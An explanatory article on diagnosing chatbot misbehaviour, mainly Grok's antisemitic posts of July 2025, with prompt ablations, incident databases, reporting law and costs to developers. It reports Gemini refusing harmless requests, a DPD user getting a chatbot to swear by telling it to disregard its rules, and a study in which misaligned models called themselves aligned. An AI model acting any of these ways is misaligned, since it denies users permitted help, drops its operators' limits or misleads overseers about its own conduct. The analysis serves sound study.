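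New York Times reporters ran Grok with dated versions of its prompt, so they could measure how the edits changed its answers without relying on xAI's account. A careful outside test like this is probably better evidence than a company's brief summary of private experiments, but outsiders have to guess at part of the setup, such as the search results or the software that assembles the context.

A published prompt shows what the developer told the model, but not how the instructions affected its outputs. It may also be incomplete, as xAI's published history was. Leaked prompts are less reliable because people usually obtain them by getting the chatbot to recite its instructions, and its answer may include text that isn't in the prompt. The wording is more credible if several people extract the same text in separate conversations.

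Timing can rule out a cause, since a change can't have caused replies that came before it. But companies often make several changes in the same week, and timing is poor evidence of which one was responsible. The chatbot's own explanation is the weakest evidence, because a chatbot normally can't inspect its weights, its training history or the company's records.

### How an ablation works

xAI blamed three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending people, to reflect the tone of a post and to be engaging. Call them Offend, Mirror and Engage. Each line can be present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible versions of the prompt. A developer would run all eight on the same hostile threads, with the same model, and count the offensive replies. The numbers below are invented, since xAI has not published its own.

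| Lines in the prompt | Offensive replies per 1,000 hostile threads (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Offend | 6 |
| Mirror | 10 |
| Engage | 4 |
| Offend and Mirror | 40 |
| Offend and Engage | 10 |
| Mirror and Engage | 14 |
| All three | 80 |

The simplest ablation starts from the full prompt and removes one line at a time. The number of offensive replies falls from 80 to 14 without Offend, to 10 without Mirror, and to 40 without Engage, so all three lines contributed. The reductions (66, 70 and 40) add up to 176, but the three lines together account for only 78 extra offensive replies, so it makes no sense here to assign each line a share of the blame.

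The results look very different when each line is added alone to an empty prompt. Offend produces 4 more offensive replies, Mirror 8 more and Engage 2 more. A developer who had tested each line separately before release might have approved all three.

The Offend and Mirror lines do much more damage together because they interact. If their effects simply added up, a prompt with both would produce 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 offensive replies. The table has 40, so the interaction accounts for the other 26. Permission to offend has the most effect when the bot is also copying the tone of a hostile thread.

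Interactions between instructions can also hide a cause. If either of two instructions is enough to produce the fault, a developer who removes them one at a time will see no change and wrongly conclude that neither causes it. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations doubles with each added instruction. The update had restored eleven instructions, which can be combined in 2,048 ways, so testing each combination on 1,000 threads would require about two million replies. In practice, engineers would remove instructions in groups to narrow the search.

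xAI's statement, which Engadget quotes at length, mentions "multiple ablations and experiments" but not which combinations the company tried. That it named three lines and described their effects mostly together would fit an interaction. It would also fit three lines that each did some harm independently.

An ablation shows the effects only of what the developer varied. If xAI kept the same weights and published prompt in every test, it could establish that the retired lines were necessary for the fault in that setting, but not that the weights and published prompt played no part.

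### Rival explanations of July 2025

xAI's explanation is that a software update restored outdated instructions by mistake. The timing supports it. Over the weekend before the update, users complained about Grok's political slant, and the antisemitic posts that made headlines came within hours of it. The mechanism is plausible too, and no outside critic has offered an explanation that accounts as well for the sudden change. But outsiders have only xAI's word for the update, for the ablations and for the claim that nobody intended to bring the instructions back.

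Many people suspected a deliberate push against political correctness instead. Information Age (2025) traced the posts to a line in the published prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Musk had been publicly complaining about Grok's politics, and xAI deleted the line on the day of the shutdown, so the company evidently suspected it too. But the line was probably not enough by itself to cause the posts, since it had been in the prompt since the weekend without producing anything comparable, and xAI later restored a version that allowed such claims if evidence supported them.

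These two explanations can both be true. Even if the retired instructions came back by accident, someone at xAI had once written that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and presumably meant it. The mistake explains why the text was there on 8 July, but not why xAI had written it. The published line may also have made the retired ones more harmful. xAI could check this by adding the published line to the ablation as a fourth line, which would require 16 versions.

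Musk put more weight on provocation by users. Neo-Nazi accounts did goad Grok, and the Mirror line would have made it unusually easy to goad. Provocation helps explain which posts appeared, but hostile users try to provoke public chatbots every day, and Grok had not been recommending Hitler the week before. The sudden increase therefore needs a cause that changed that night. Grok also made some of the Nazi references without any prompting.

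Grok's training must also have contributed something, because a model can only repeat an antisemitic meme that it has learned or can read in its context. Training may have contributed more than that. Musk had asked X users for training material in June, and when he announced an improved Grok on 4 July, he did not say whether its weights had changed. xAI maintains that the fault was independent of the underlying model. An outsider could test this by giving the same prompt and threads to several models. Dubiński and colleagues ran a similar test when they put two of the blamed lines into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-4.1. They saw no misaligned answers, but their questions were far milder than the threads on X.

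On the public evidence, the restored instructions are the most likely reason that Grok changed overnight. xAI did not release the evidence needed to tell how much the model and the published prompt contributed: the full text given to the model, the rates for each version in the ablation, the number of threads tested, and the records of how the old instructions got back into use. xAI also did not explain in its statement who had written those instructions or why it had retired them. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked what xAI does to limit antisemitic content in its training data and which safety tests it completes before it updates Grok in public.

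### What Devin Kim alleges

Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025, gave a different account when he sued xAI and its owner SpaceX in California on 9 June 2026. He claims that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Kim now heads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

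*Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) traces the cause further back than xAI does. It alleges that in June 2025 Kim began studying Grok's political bias and its treatment of racial groups with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. According to the complaint, early results pointed to biases that called for better training, and Kim warned his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba. xAI allegedly gave Grok "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" to overcome a supposed bias instead of correcting the training, and these instructions produced the posts about Hitler. The complaint also alleges that Musk wanted the company's models to reject anything he perceived as "woke", but that he expected proper safety tests and Ba resisted them.

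After the incident, Kim moved to the safety team full time. He says he found there that Grok's newest model consistently treated some racial groups worse than others, and that he traced this to xAI's original training of the model. He sent a written report to the legal department in August and presented the findings to Musk. Ba fired him on 15 September, the week Kim had planned to present the work to the company's leaders.

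Kim worked inside the company on a related problem, so his account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But his allegations are untested, he is seeking damages, and the complaint includes neither the text of the instructions nor any data. The dates in it are also hard to reconcile, because Kim attributes the posts to instructions meant to correct the "Grok 4 models" but dates the release of Grok 4 to 9 July, the day after the posts. Perhaps xAI was already using Grok 4 or its instructions on X, but Kim does not claim this in the complaint. His later findings don't establish what caused the July posts either, since a model that treats racial groups unequally won't necessarily praise Hitler.

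Kim's lawyers and xAI both blame Grok's instructions. The lawyers overstate the disagreement when they summarise xAI's account as blaming "bad code", since xAI said the code had only restored the instructions. The two sides disagree about whether xAI meant Grok to have such instructions in July, and whether the instructions covered up a problem that better training should have fixed.

The court may never decide either point, because the case depends on why Ba fired Kim. Useful evidence could still emerge if the parties have to exchange documents. Kim's August 2025 report would be especially informative, since he wrote it before the lawsuit.

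### Asking the chatbot

Journalists often ask a misbehaving chatbot what is wrong with it and print the answer. During the July incident, Grok told users that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialled down the woke filters", Information Age reported. When asked about its missing posts, Grok denied deleting them and said it suspected "the higher-ups at xAI pulling strings". After xAI published its apology, Grok gave a different explanation, telling a critic in a reply quoted by Engadget that "we fixed a bug" in which deprecated code had made it an "unwitting echo for extremist posts".

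Each of Grok's explanations matched one that people were already giving on X, where Grok reads posts and can search for more. xAI was deleting posts, but any user could have guessed that. The later explanation is closer to xAI's findings because it repeats them, so a journalist who cited both xAI and Grok would have only one source.

The persona also affects how a bot explains its own behaviour, so the bot's explanation is itself an output that needs explaining. A bot instructed to offend the politically correct is likely to describe its behaviour as a victory over "woke filters", whatever the technical cause.

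Experiments support this caution. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, producing six misaligned models. They showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled. The three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials.

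The other three models chose the aligned description every time, although they were harmful too. The researchers asked every model 350 questions, ten times each. The table shows how often these three gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the "aligned" description |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 65% | Always |
| Security advice | 97% | Always |
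| Legal advice | 92% | Always |

The researchers also showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. It picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful.

These three models' self-descriptions were somewhat informative. When the researchers asked them to rate themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they averaged 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. But a developer who relied on asking the models to choose between two descriptions of themselves would have judged all three safe.

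Even the models that called themselves misaligned may not have introspected. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious character can describe itself as malicious simply because such a character would talk that way. A chatbot's self-report is therefore useful mainly as a lead. If a chatbot claims to have a certain instruction, as Grok did in May 2025, someone with access to the logs can look for it.

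### Two poorly explained cases of swearing

In January 2024 the musician Ashley Beauchamp tried to find a missing parcel through the delivery company DPD's chatbot and got no help. Beauchamp then asked it for a poem about a useless chatbot and told it to swear and disregard any rules. The chatbot swore and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and switched off the AI part of the chat.

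This explanation leaves open what the update changed. It may have loosened the bot's instructions, disabled a filter or introduced a different model. The weakness may also have predated the update and gone unnoticed because nobody had made the same request. DPD could have tested this by giving Beauchamp's messages to the previous version. If that version had refused to swear, the update would be the likely cause. DPD published neither such a test nor the bot's instructions.

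ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026 is harder to explain because users had not asked for it. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, the editor Graham Barlow describes a casual chat about a television series in which ChatGPT used the f-word, though he had said nothing stronger than "God damn". Colleagues and Reddit users had noticed the same change. Not all of them minded, and Barlow liked it, so much of this swearing was at most mildly offensive.

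Barlow suspected that the cause was the Model Spec, which OpenAI had revised that week. Under the spec, models should avoid swearing by default, but the tone of a conversation can override this guideline, as when a user asks for a realistic pirate. Barlow admitted not knowing whether OpenAI had intended the change. OpenAI had already published both the guideline and the pirate example in February 2025, which weakens this explanation. Revising the document also doesn't alter ChatGPT unless OpenAI changes the chatbot's training or instructions to match.

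A new model is a more likely cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) dates a change of ChatGPT's default models to 6 August, about two weeks before Barlow's article. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a Business Insider report, notes that the swearing increased around the time free users moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Luna. Some users thought the chatbot was copying their style. One, who had joked about breaking ChatGPT after it began mirroring her profanity, got a recipe for "big ass kolaches", a kind of pastry. Both explanations could be right if the new model imitates users more readily than the old one.

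This is still an argument from timing. OpenAI declined to comment, although its Model Spec of October 2025 promises "further transparency" when the company significantly adapts its models' behaviour. Someone with access to both models could test the idea by sending them the same few thousand casual conversations, with and without mild swearing by the user. This would distinguish a general increase in swearing from a stronger tendency to mirror the user.

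A wider trend of swearing in newer models probably doesn't explain the ChatGPT outputs. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) describes a count by the evaluation firm Vals, which found that models trained after July 2026 swear more than earlier ones. The ChatGPT models of early August came out too soon to fit easily into the later group. Of the 102 models Vals checked, 88 never swore, and the others did so almost entirely in their written reasoning, not in the replies that users see. They mostly swore when stuck on difficult tasks, and a pastry recipe is not that kind of task. Attempts with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all attempts. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, doesn't fully understand the cause of the trend either.

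### What incident databases count

Someone who wants to know how common such incidents are will probably turn to a public database such as the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news article, and editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. They group reports about the same event into one incident, such as incident 6, which covers Tay.

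The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on software. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news articles, groups them by event and labels each event an incident if harm has occurred or a hazard if it might. The summaries and the reasons for each label are marked "AI generated", with a warning not to treat them as the OECD's official views.

When incident records are based on news reports, a new article about an old harm can create a new record. OECD's *xAI Faces Lawsuit Over Unsafe AI Practices and Harmful Content Generation* (2026) covers Kim's lawsuit, but it got its label because Grok had previously generated offensive content and explicit images. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* is based on a disclosure that SpaceX made before selling shares to the public. The lawsuit and the disclosure both matter,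 but someone counting entries by date could mistake them for new chatbot failures.

The size of an incident hardly affects the count. DPD's single conversation and Grok's 16 hours of posts can each be one entry. An incident in private chats may get no entry if nobody publishes a screenshot. BlenderBot 3's raters found about ten times as many inappropriate replies as its users had flagged, and newspapers reported only a handful. Famous companies and public bots are therefore likely to be overrepresented.

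The number of entries in an incident database can rise because journalists cover a larger share of offensive episodes, even if fewer occur. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes in a year and journalists cover 2% of them, adding 20 entries to the database. If there are 800 episodes the next year and journalists cover 4%, the database gains 32 entries. To measure the rate of offensive replies, researchers also need the total number of chatbot replies, which companies seldom publish.

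The databases are more useful for finding cases than for establishing causes. An entry usually gives the cause that journalists reported, and early reports are often wrong. An entry on Grok based only on articles from 8 July would probably mention the published prompt and omit the retired instructions, which xAI revealed only days later.

### Whether the law requires a report

Database editors can't make a company explain an offensive output. Governments can, but the reporting duties in force in December 2026 were written mainly for physical harm, cyberattacks and catastrophes. If Grok praised Hitler on X again this month, those duties might not require xAI to explain why.

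The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that leading models exceed. A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not ordinary chatbots.

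An incident is serious under the Act if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. An obscene or insulting reply will normally cause none of these. If abuse by a chatbot drove a user to self-harm, the developer would have to report the incident because of the harm to health.

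Praise of Hitler is a harder case. EU countries have to criminalise public incitement to racial hatred, so a lawyer could argue that a bot that posts such incitement has led to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. But hateful text isn't automatically such a breach, and it is unclear who would have breached an obligation. Under the voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter xAI has signed, a company has 15 days to send the AI Office a first report on an incident of this type. The report need not be public.

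The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates X as a platform, imposes no general duty to report offensive posts. A hosting service must promptly inform the police or courts if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, which could cover a credible threat but not a slur. Very large platforms, including X, must also assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A major change to Grok could require such an assessment. However, platforms publish their assessments only later, and the assessments don't have to identify the line in a prompt that caused a particular post.

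California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of the model. Certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls also count. Grok's posts would not come close to meeting any of these conditions.

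New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Lawmakers amended its definitions to follow California's closely, so it will not cover offensive replies either.

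## What incidents cost developers

An offensive output can harm a developer even when no law makes the developer explain it. The developer's reputational cost is what it loses because customers, investors, staff or authorities think worse of it after an incident. Investors may sell its shares. Users may leave, advertisers may spend less, and companies and government agencies may buy from a rival. Regulators can investigate, and courts can award damages. Some engineers may resign, and the rest have to spend time on repairs.

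Each kind of loss needs its own evidence. A company's market value can fall by billions of dollars in a day and recover within a month, while an agency that picks another chatbot leaves no public trace. Adding the losses together risks counting some twice, because a fall in market value already includes the lost customers and fines that investors expect.

### Gemini's historical images

The largest one-day loss that people commonly blame on a tuning error involved pictures drawn by Google's chatbot Gemini. In February 2024, users found that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo Australia (2024) reported that it also seemed to refuse to draw white people, which some users considered racist. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, about three weeks after launching the feature.

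The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

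Google had tuned how Gemini drew people, which is not quite the same as tuning its persona. But the error resembles the one in Grok's prompt, where an instruction that was harmless in most threads did damage in hateful ones. Showing a varied group of people makes sense in a picture of football players but not in one of German soldiers in 1943. Raghavan did not say whether Google had trained the model to vary the people it drew or had rewritten users' requests before the model received them, so outsiders can't tell which kind of tuning went wrong.

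Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Google did not restore Gemini's ability to generate images of people until late August, and at first only for paying customers. The company has not published what the repair cost, but for about six months it could not offer a feature that its competitors could.

### Measuring a loss in the share price

On Monday 26 February, the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.4%. Economists use an event study to estimate how much of such a fall to attribute to one event. They compare the share's return with the return it would probably have had otherwise:

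abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return usually comes from the share's past relationship with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and β is the percentage the share typically moves when the market moves by 1%. A researcher estimates both from several months of earlier trading. A rough calculation can use α = 0 and β = 1.1, which are plausible values for Alphabet. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.4% that Monday, so the expected return was 1.1 × (−0.4%) = −0.44%. The abnormal return was −4.4% − (−0.44%), or about −4.0%. Alphabet was worth roughly $1.8 trillion, so the abnormal loss was about $70 billion.

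The abnormal return can also be negative on a day when the price rises. On the Thursday when Google paused the feature, Alphabet gained about 1.1%, but strong results from the chipmaker Nvidia had lifted the whole market by 2.1%. Alphabet's expected return was 2.3%, so its abnormal return was about −1.2%. That figure is weak evidence that the pause hurt the stock, since good news about chips may have helped Alphabet less than other companies.

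The historical images also may not explain the whole $70 billion fall in market value. They had been spreading for days, and Google had already paused the feature and apologised, so something newer may have moved the share price on Monday. Over the weekend, users had shared some of Gemini's written answers, including one that left open whether Elon Musk's posts or Hitler had harmed society more. Many investors were also worried that Google was falling behind OpenAI. If they saw the images as further evidence of that, the fall reflected their doubts about Google's AI in general, which a better-tuned image generator would not have removed.

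Ordinary share price movements also make an incident's cost hard to measure. Suppose Alphabet's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points a day. A loss of 4 points is then unusual, but the shares had dropped 7.5% on 31 January after its results disappointed investors. It is even harder to tell whether the loss lasts, because the noise grows with the square root of the number of days. Over 15 trading days the standard deviation is 1.5 × √15 ≈ 5.8 points, which is larger than the loss itself.

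By 18 March Alphabet's share price was higher than before the fall. It jumped that day after a report that Apple was discussing using Gemini in iPhones, so the recovery doesn't prove that the images had cost Alphabet nothing. The report suggests that a large potential customer was still interested a month later.

### What governments did about Grok

xAI was a private company in July 2025, so no public share price recorded how investors reacted when Grok praised Hitler. The clearest consequences came from governments.

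Turkey acted first. On 9 July, an Ankara court ordered a block on Grok content after the bot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Yaman Akdeniz, an internet-law scholar quoted by Reuters, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts. The order did not ban Grok entirely, so xAI lost little business in Turkey.

On the same day, Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, announced that Poland would report xAI to the European Commission. Grok had also abused Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. The Commission replied that it was in contact with X. As far as is publicly known, the complaint led to no separate penalty. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other matters, including the way it sold blue check marks.

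The Commission became more active, apparently because Grok made sexualised images of real people around the turn of the year. It opened a formal investigation of Grok's use on X in January 2026. It also ordered X to keep its records on the chatbot because of concerns about both the images and Holocaust denial, according to Digital Watch's *xAI issues apology over Grok’s offensive posts*.

The effect on US government purchases was mixed. On 14 July, less than a week after Grok's posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Wired reported in August that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government, had been about to announce a partnership with xAI but dropped the company after the posts.

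The exclusion ended in September, when the agency agreed to offer Grok to federal departments for 42 cents each over 18 months. At that price, xAI can't have lost much direct revenue from the delay. A greater loss may have been the users that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could win in the meantime with the nearly free offers they had already made.

Federal agencies have hardly used Grok since. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* reports on a Reuters review of the agencies' 2025 AI inventories, which named the supplier in more than 400 cases.

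| Supplier | Federal uses identified |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 234 |
| Google | 33 |
| Anthropic | 26 |
| xAI | 3 |

The July posts may have contributed to xAI's low number, but the table can't show how much. OpenAI had been selling to organisations for years before xAI had a product, and agencies may have preferred rival models for ordinary reasons such as price or quality. By May 2026 the military had approved xAI's models for use in classified systems, so the posts did not keep xAI out of that market.

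### What xAI gained afterwards

Investors kept financing xAI. SpaceX reportedly agreed in the same month to invest $2 billion in it, but Musk controlled both companies, so this was hardly an independent judgement. The $20 billion xAI raised in January 2026 is better evidence, because much of it came from outside investors. SpaceX bought xAI the following month and went public in June, raising $75 billion according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

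Those investors were buying rockets and satellites as well as a chatbot. Much of the AI unit's later growth also had little to do with Grok. SiliconANGLE reported that the unit had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, of which $1.6 billion came from renting out computing capacity. A company that rents processors for its own models has no particular reason to care what Grok says. One such customer is Anthropic, which had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month.

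The unit's revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the growth to computing leases, Grok and the newly acquired coding tool Cursor. The cost of the July posts can't be calculated from this total, because the lease revenue would hide even a large loss of Grok subscribers.

The user figures are more direct. Fortune (2026) reported in June that 117 million people were using Grok and that 1.6% of them, about 1.9 million, paid for it. Many people were evidently willing to use Grok a year after the posts, but one count doesn't show how many others had left or never tried it. SpaceX has told investors that downloads of the Grok app can fluctuate and decline for periods because of competitors' releases and product updates. SpaceX has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the explanation is plausible.

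Advertisers can do more damage to X than to most developers, because X depends on them and Grok's replies appear beside their advertisements. Apple, Disney and IBM stopped advertising on X in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that X and xAI together had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter. Most of the decline probably came before Grok's offensive posts, since X had already lost many advertisers by then.

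The effect on staff is just as hard to isolate. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned the day after Grok's posts without giving a reason, and some people assumed the two were connected. The New York Times reported that she had discussed leaving with colleagues before the posts appeared. If a court accepts Devin Kim's account of his dismissal, xAI also gave up some of its safety expertise. Bloomberg Government reported that SOC Investment Group, which represents shareholders, complained to the US financial regulator in June 2026 that SpaceX's filing had not mentioned the departures of xAI's co-founders. Those departures followed the merger, and nothing published ties them to Grok's persona.

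xAI has not disclosed how many hours its engineers spent on the July repairs, but they took only a few days, a modest expense for a company of this size. The larger cost may have been the work those engineers put off in the week xAI released Grok 4.

### What SpaceX told investors

A company must describe the main risks to its business before selling shares to the public in the United States. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes Grok's permissive modes among these risks. SpaceX describes "Spicy" Imagine Mode, which makes images and videos, and "Unhinged" Voice Mode, a combative speaking persona, as "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings". It lists reputational harm first among the heightened risks from these modes, which also include content that people could see as harassing, abusive or discriminatory.

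The document also explains how this harm could lose the company money. Users or advertisers could turn against the company, authorities could take action, and SpaceX could become unable to distribute its products in some countries or through some partners. Apple and Google are such partners. Both can remove an app that breaks their content rules, so a developer can lose customers who have no complaint about its chatbot.

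Reuters reporters Satter, Wang and Dastin note that disclosing risks helps protect a company from later lawsuits and doesn't mean the company expects each one to happen. But SpaceX also said it had already lost access to certain markets. Several countries had moved to block Grok after the sexualised images, and Brazil had temporarily blocked X in 2024 for defying a judge's order.

The warning is mostly about behaviour that SpaceX sells on purpose, whereas Grok's praise of Hitler was, by xAI's account, a mistake. "Unhinged" mode is still relevant to persona tuning because a developer that maintains an abusive persona has to keep it from affecting its other personas. SpaceX evidently considers the modes worth the risk. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* mentions Musk's rule from March 2026 that Grok's image generator may produce anything allowed in an R-rated film.

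SpaceX's IPO filing listed a $530 million reserve for possible litigation losses as of December 2025 (Zeff and Dave, 2026, *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). The reserve covers litigation generally, and only some of it may relate to Grok. The Grok complaints in question concern sexualised images, not insults or praise of extremists, so the figure doesn't measure what persona tuning cost the company.

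By August 2026, SpaceX had recorded $354 million for losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable", according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). This was lower than the earlier figure, possibly because SpaceX had paid some claims or revised its estimates. Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026) shows how broad the reserve is, mentioning disputes over privacy, patents, content moderation and deepfakes.

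The accounting rule also leaves out any claim whose cost the company can't yet estimate, however serious it is. The reserve could therefore be much higher than what Grok has cost so far and still be much lower than what it will eventually cost. SpaceX can afford it either way, since its *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, about 145 times the August reserve.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over the sexualised images on 23 November 2026, and Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The images have brought SpaceX more legal trouble than Grok's text, partly because they have identifiable victims, who can claim damages and are protected by many laws. Someone who reads a chatbot's antisemitic post usually has no comparable claim, particularly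 in the United States, where the Constitution protects most hateful speech.

### Whom people blame

Lawsuits and contracts reveal little about ordinary customers. Researchers have studied such customers in experiments that vary only who or what made an error.

In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) told participants about a company whose mistake had harmed its customers. Some read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and others that a person had. Across eight experiments, participants judged the company less harshly when an algorithm was at fault. They saw an algorithm as less able to intend and plan its actions, so they held it less responsible for the harm, which made them more lenient towards the company.

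A chatbot developer can't expect the same leniency. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also found that people judged the company more harshly if the algorithm had human features, used machine learning, did a subjective task or interacted with customers. A chatbot with a name and a sense of humour meets all four conditions. Persona tuning usually aims to make a chatbot seem more like a person, so it may remove some of the leniency people show when a less human program makes a mistake.

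*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) combines records of real customer-service chats with experiments. Customers who were already angry were less satisfied and thought less of the company when the chatbot had human features. Customers who weren't angry showed no such effect. The researchers think a humanlike bot raises expectations of what it can do, and that angry customers react more strongly when it disappoints them.

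Pavone, Meyer-Waarden and Munzel (2023), in *Rage Against the Machine*, compared failures by chatbots with failures by human staff. Participants blamed the company more when a chatbot had served them, apparently because they didn't think a chatbot could be responsible for anything. This looks like the opposite of Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's result, although both results depend on people believing that machines lack intentions. Perhaps people excuse a company when they read about an algorithm's mistake, but look for somebody to blame when a chatbot has just failed them.

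An offensive output can also damage other developers. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on errors in government services, such as the allocation of benefits. After reading that one AI system had failed, participants expected another to fail too. They were less likely to expect one official's error to be repeated by another official. The researchers attribute this difference to people seeing AI systems as much more similar to each other than humans are.

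If this applies to chatbots, Grok's posts also made people trust ChatGPT and Claude a little less. xAI would then have borne only part of the damage, and a developer in that position has too little reason to prevent the next incident. The effect may be weaker for chatbots than for anonymous government systems, because chatbots have well-known brands and rivals can use advertising to distinguish themselves from Grok.

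These experiments concern mistakes and poor service, not insults or praise for Hitler. Most also measure what people say they would do. Someone who condemns a company in a questionnaire may still use its product, especially if friends or colleagues do.

### When users miss the old persona

A developer that tones down a persona in response to complaints can anger other users. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied two such changes. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model, and many users found the new model colder.

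*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports an analysis of 54,861 posts from the Reddit forums for the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each change.

| Change | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about loss that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% | about 20% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% | about 15% |

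Many users described the change as the loss of a relationship. They wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", and some posts contained words such as "suicide" or "can't cope". De Freitas stresses that the study measured language and made no clinical assessments. People who post on these forums are also probably heavier users than average.

The change of persona can't explain all of the anger about GPT-5. The feature that chose between faster and more thorough versions of the model failed for part of the launch day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Some paying customers also complained about new usage limits. The rise in posts about loss is therefore better evidence of attachment than the rise in negative posts. A rise in posts about loss is also easier to interpret for Replika, where the company had removed one particular behaviour.

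OpenAI gave way about a day after the launch, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. A week later, the company made GPT-5 warmer. It finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given how many people use ChatGPT, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

A developer can therefore lose users whether it strengthens a chatbot's persona or tones it down. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that flattered people too much, and four months later users protested against a model that flattered them less. Replika's owner fared worse. It upset customers by removing the role play in 2023, and Italy still fined it €5 million in 2025.

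SpaceX would probably meet similar resistance if it withdrew Grok's "Unhinged" mode, because people who choose an abusive persona presumably enjoy it. Advance notice may not help much. Replika gave no warning and drew a stronger reaction than OpenAI, which had announced GPT-5 beforehand, but Replika's users were also more attached, which may explain the difference. Keeping the old persona available for a while seems to calm people more reliably, but the developer must then keep running and testing a version it wanted to retire.
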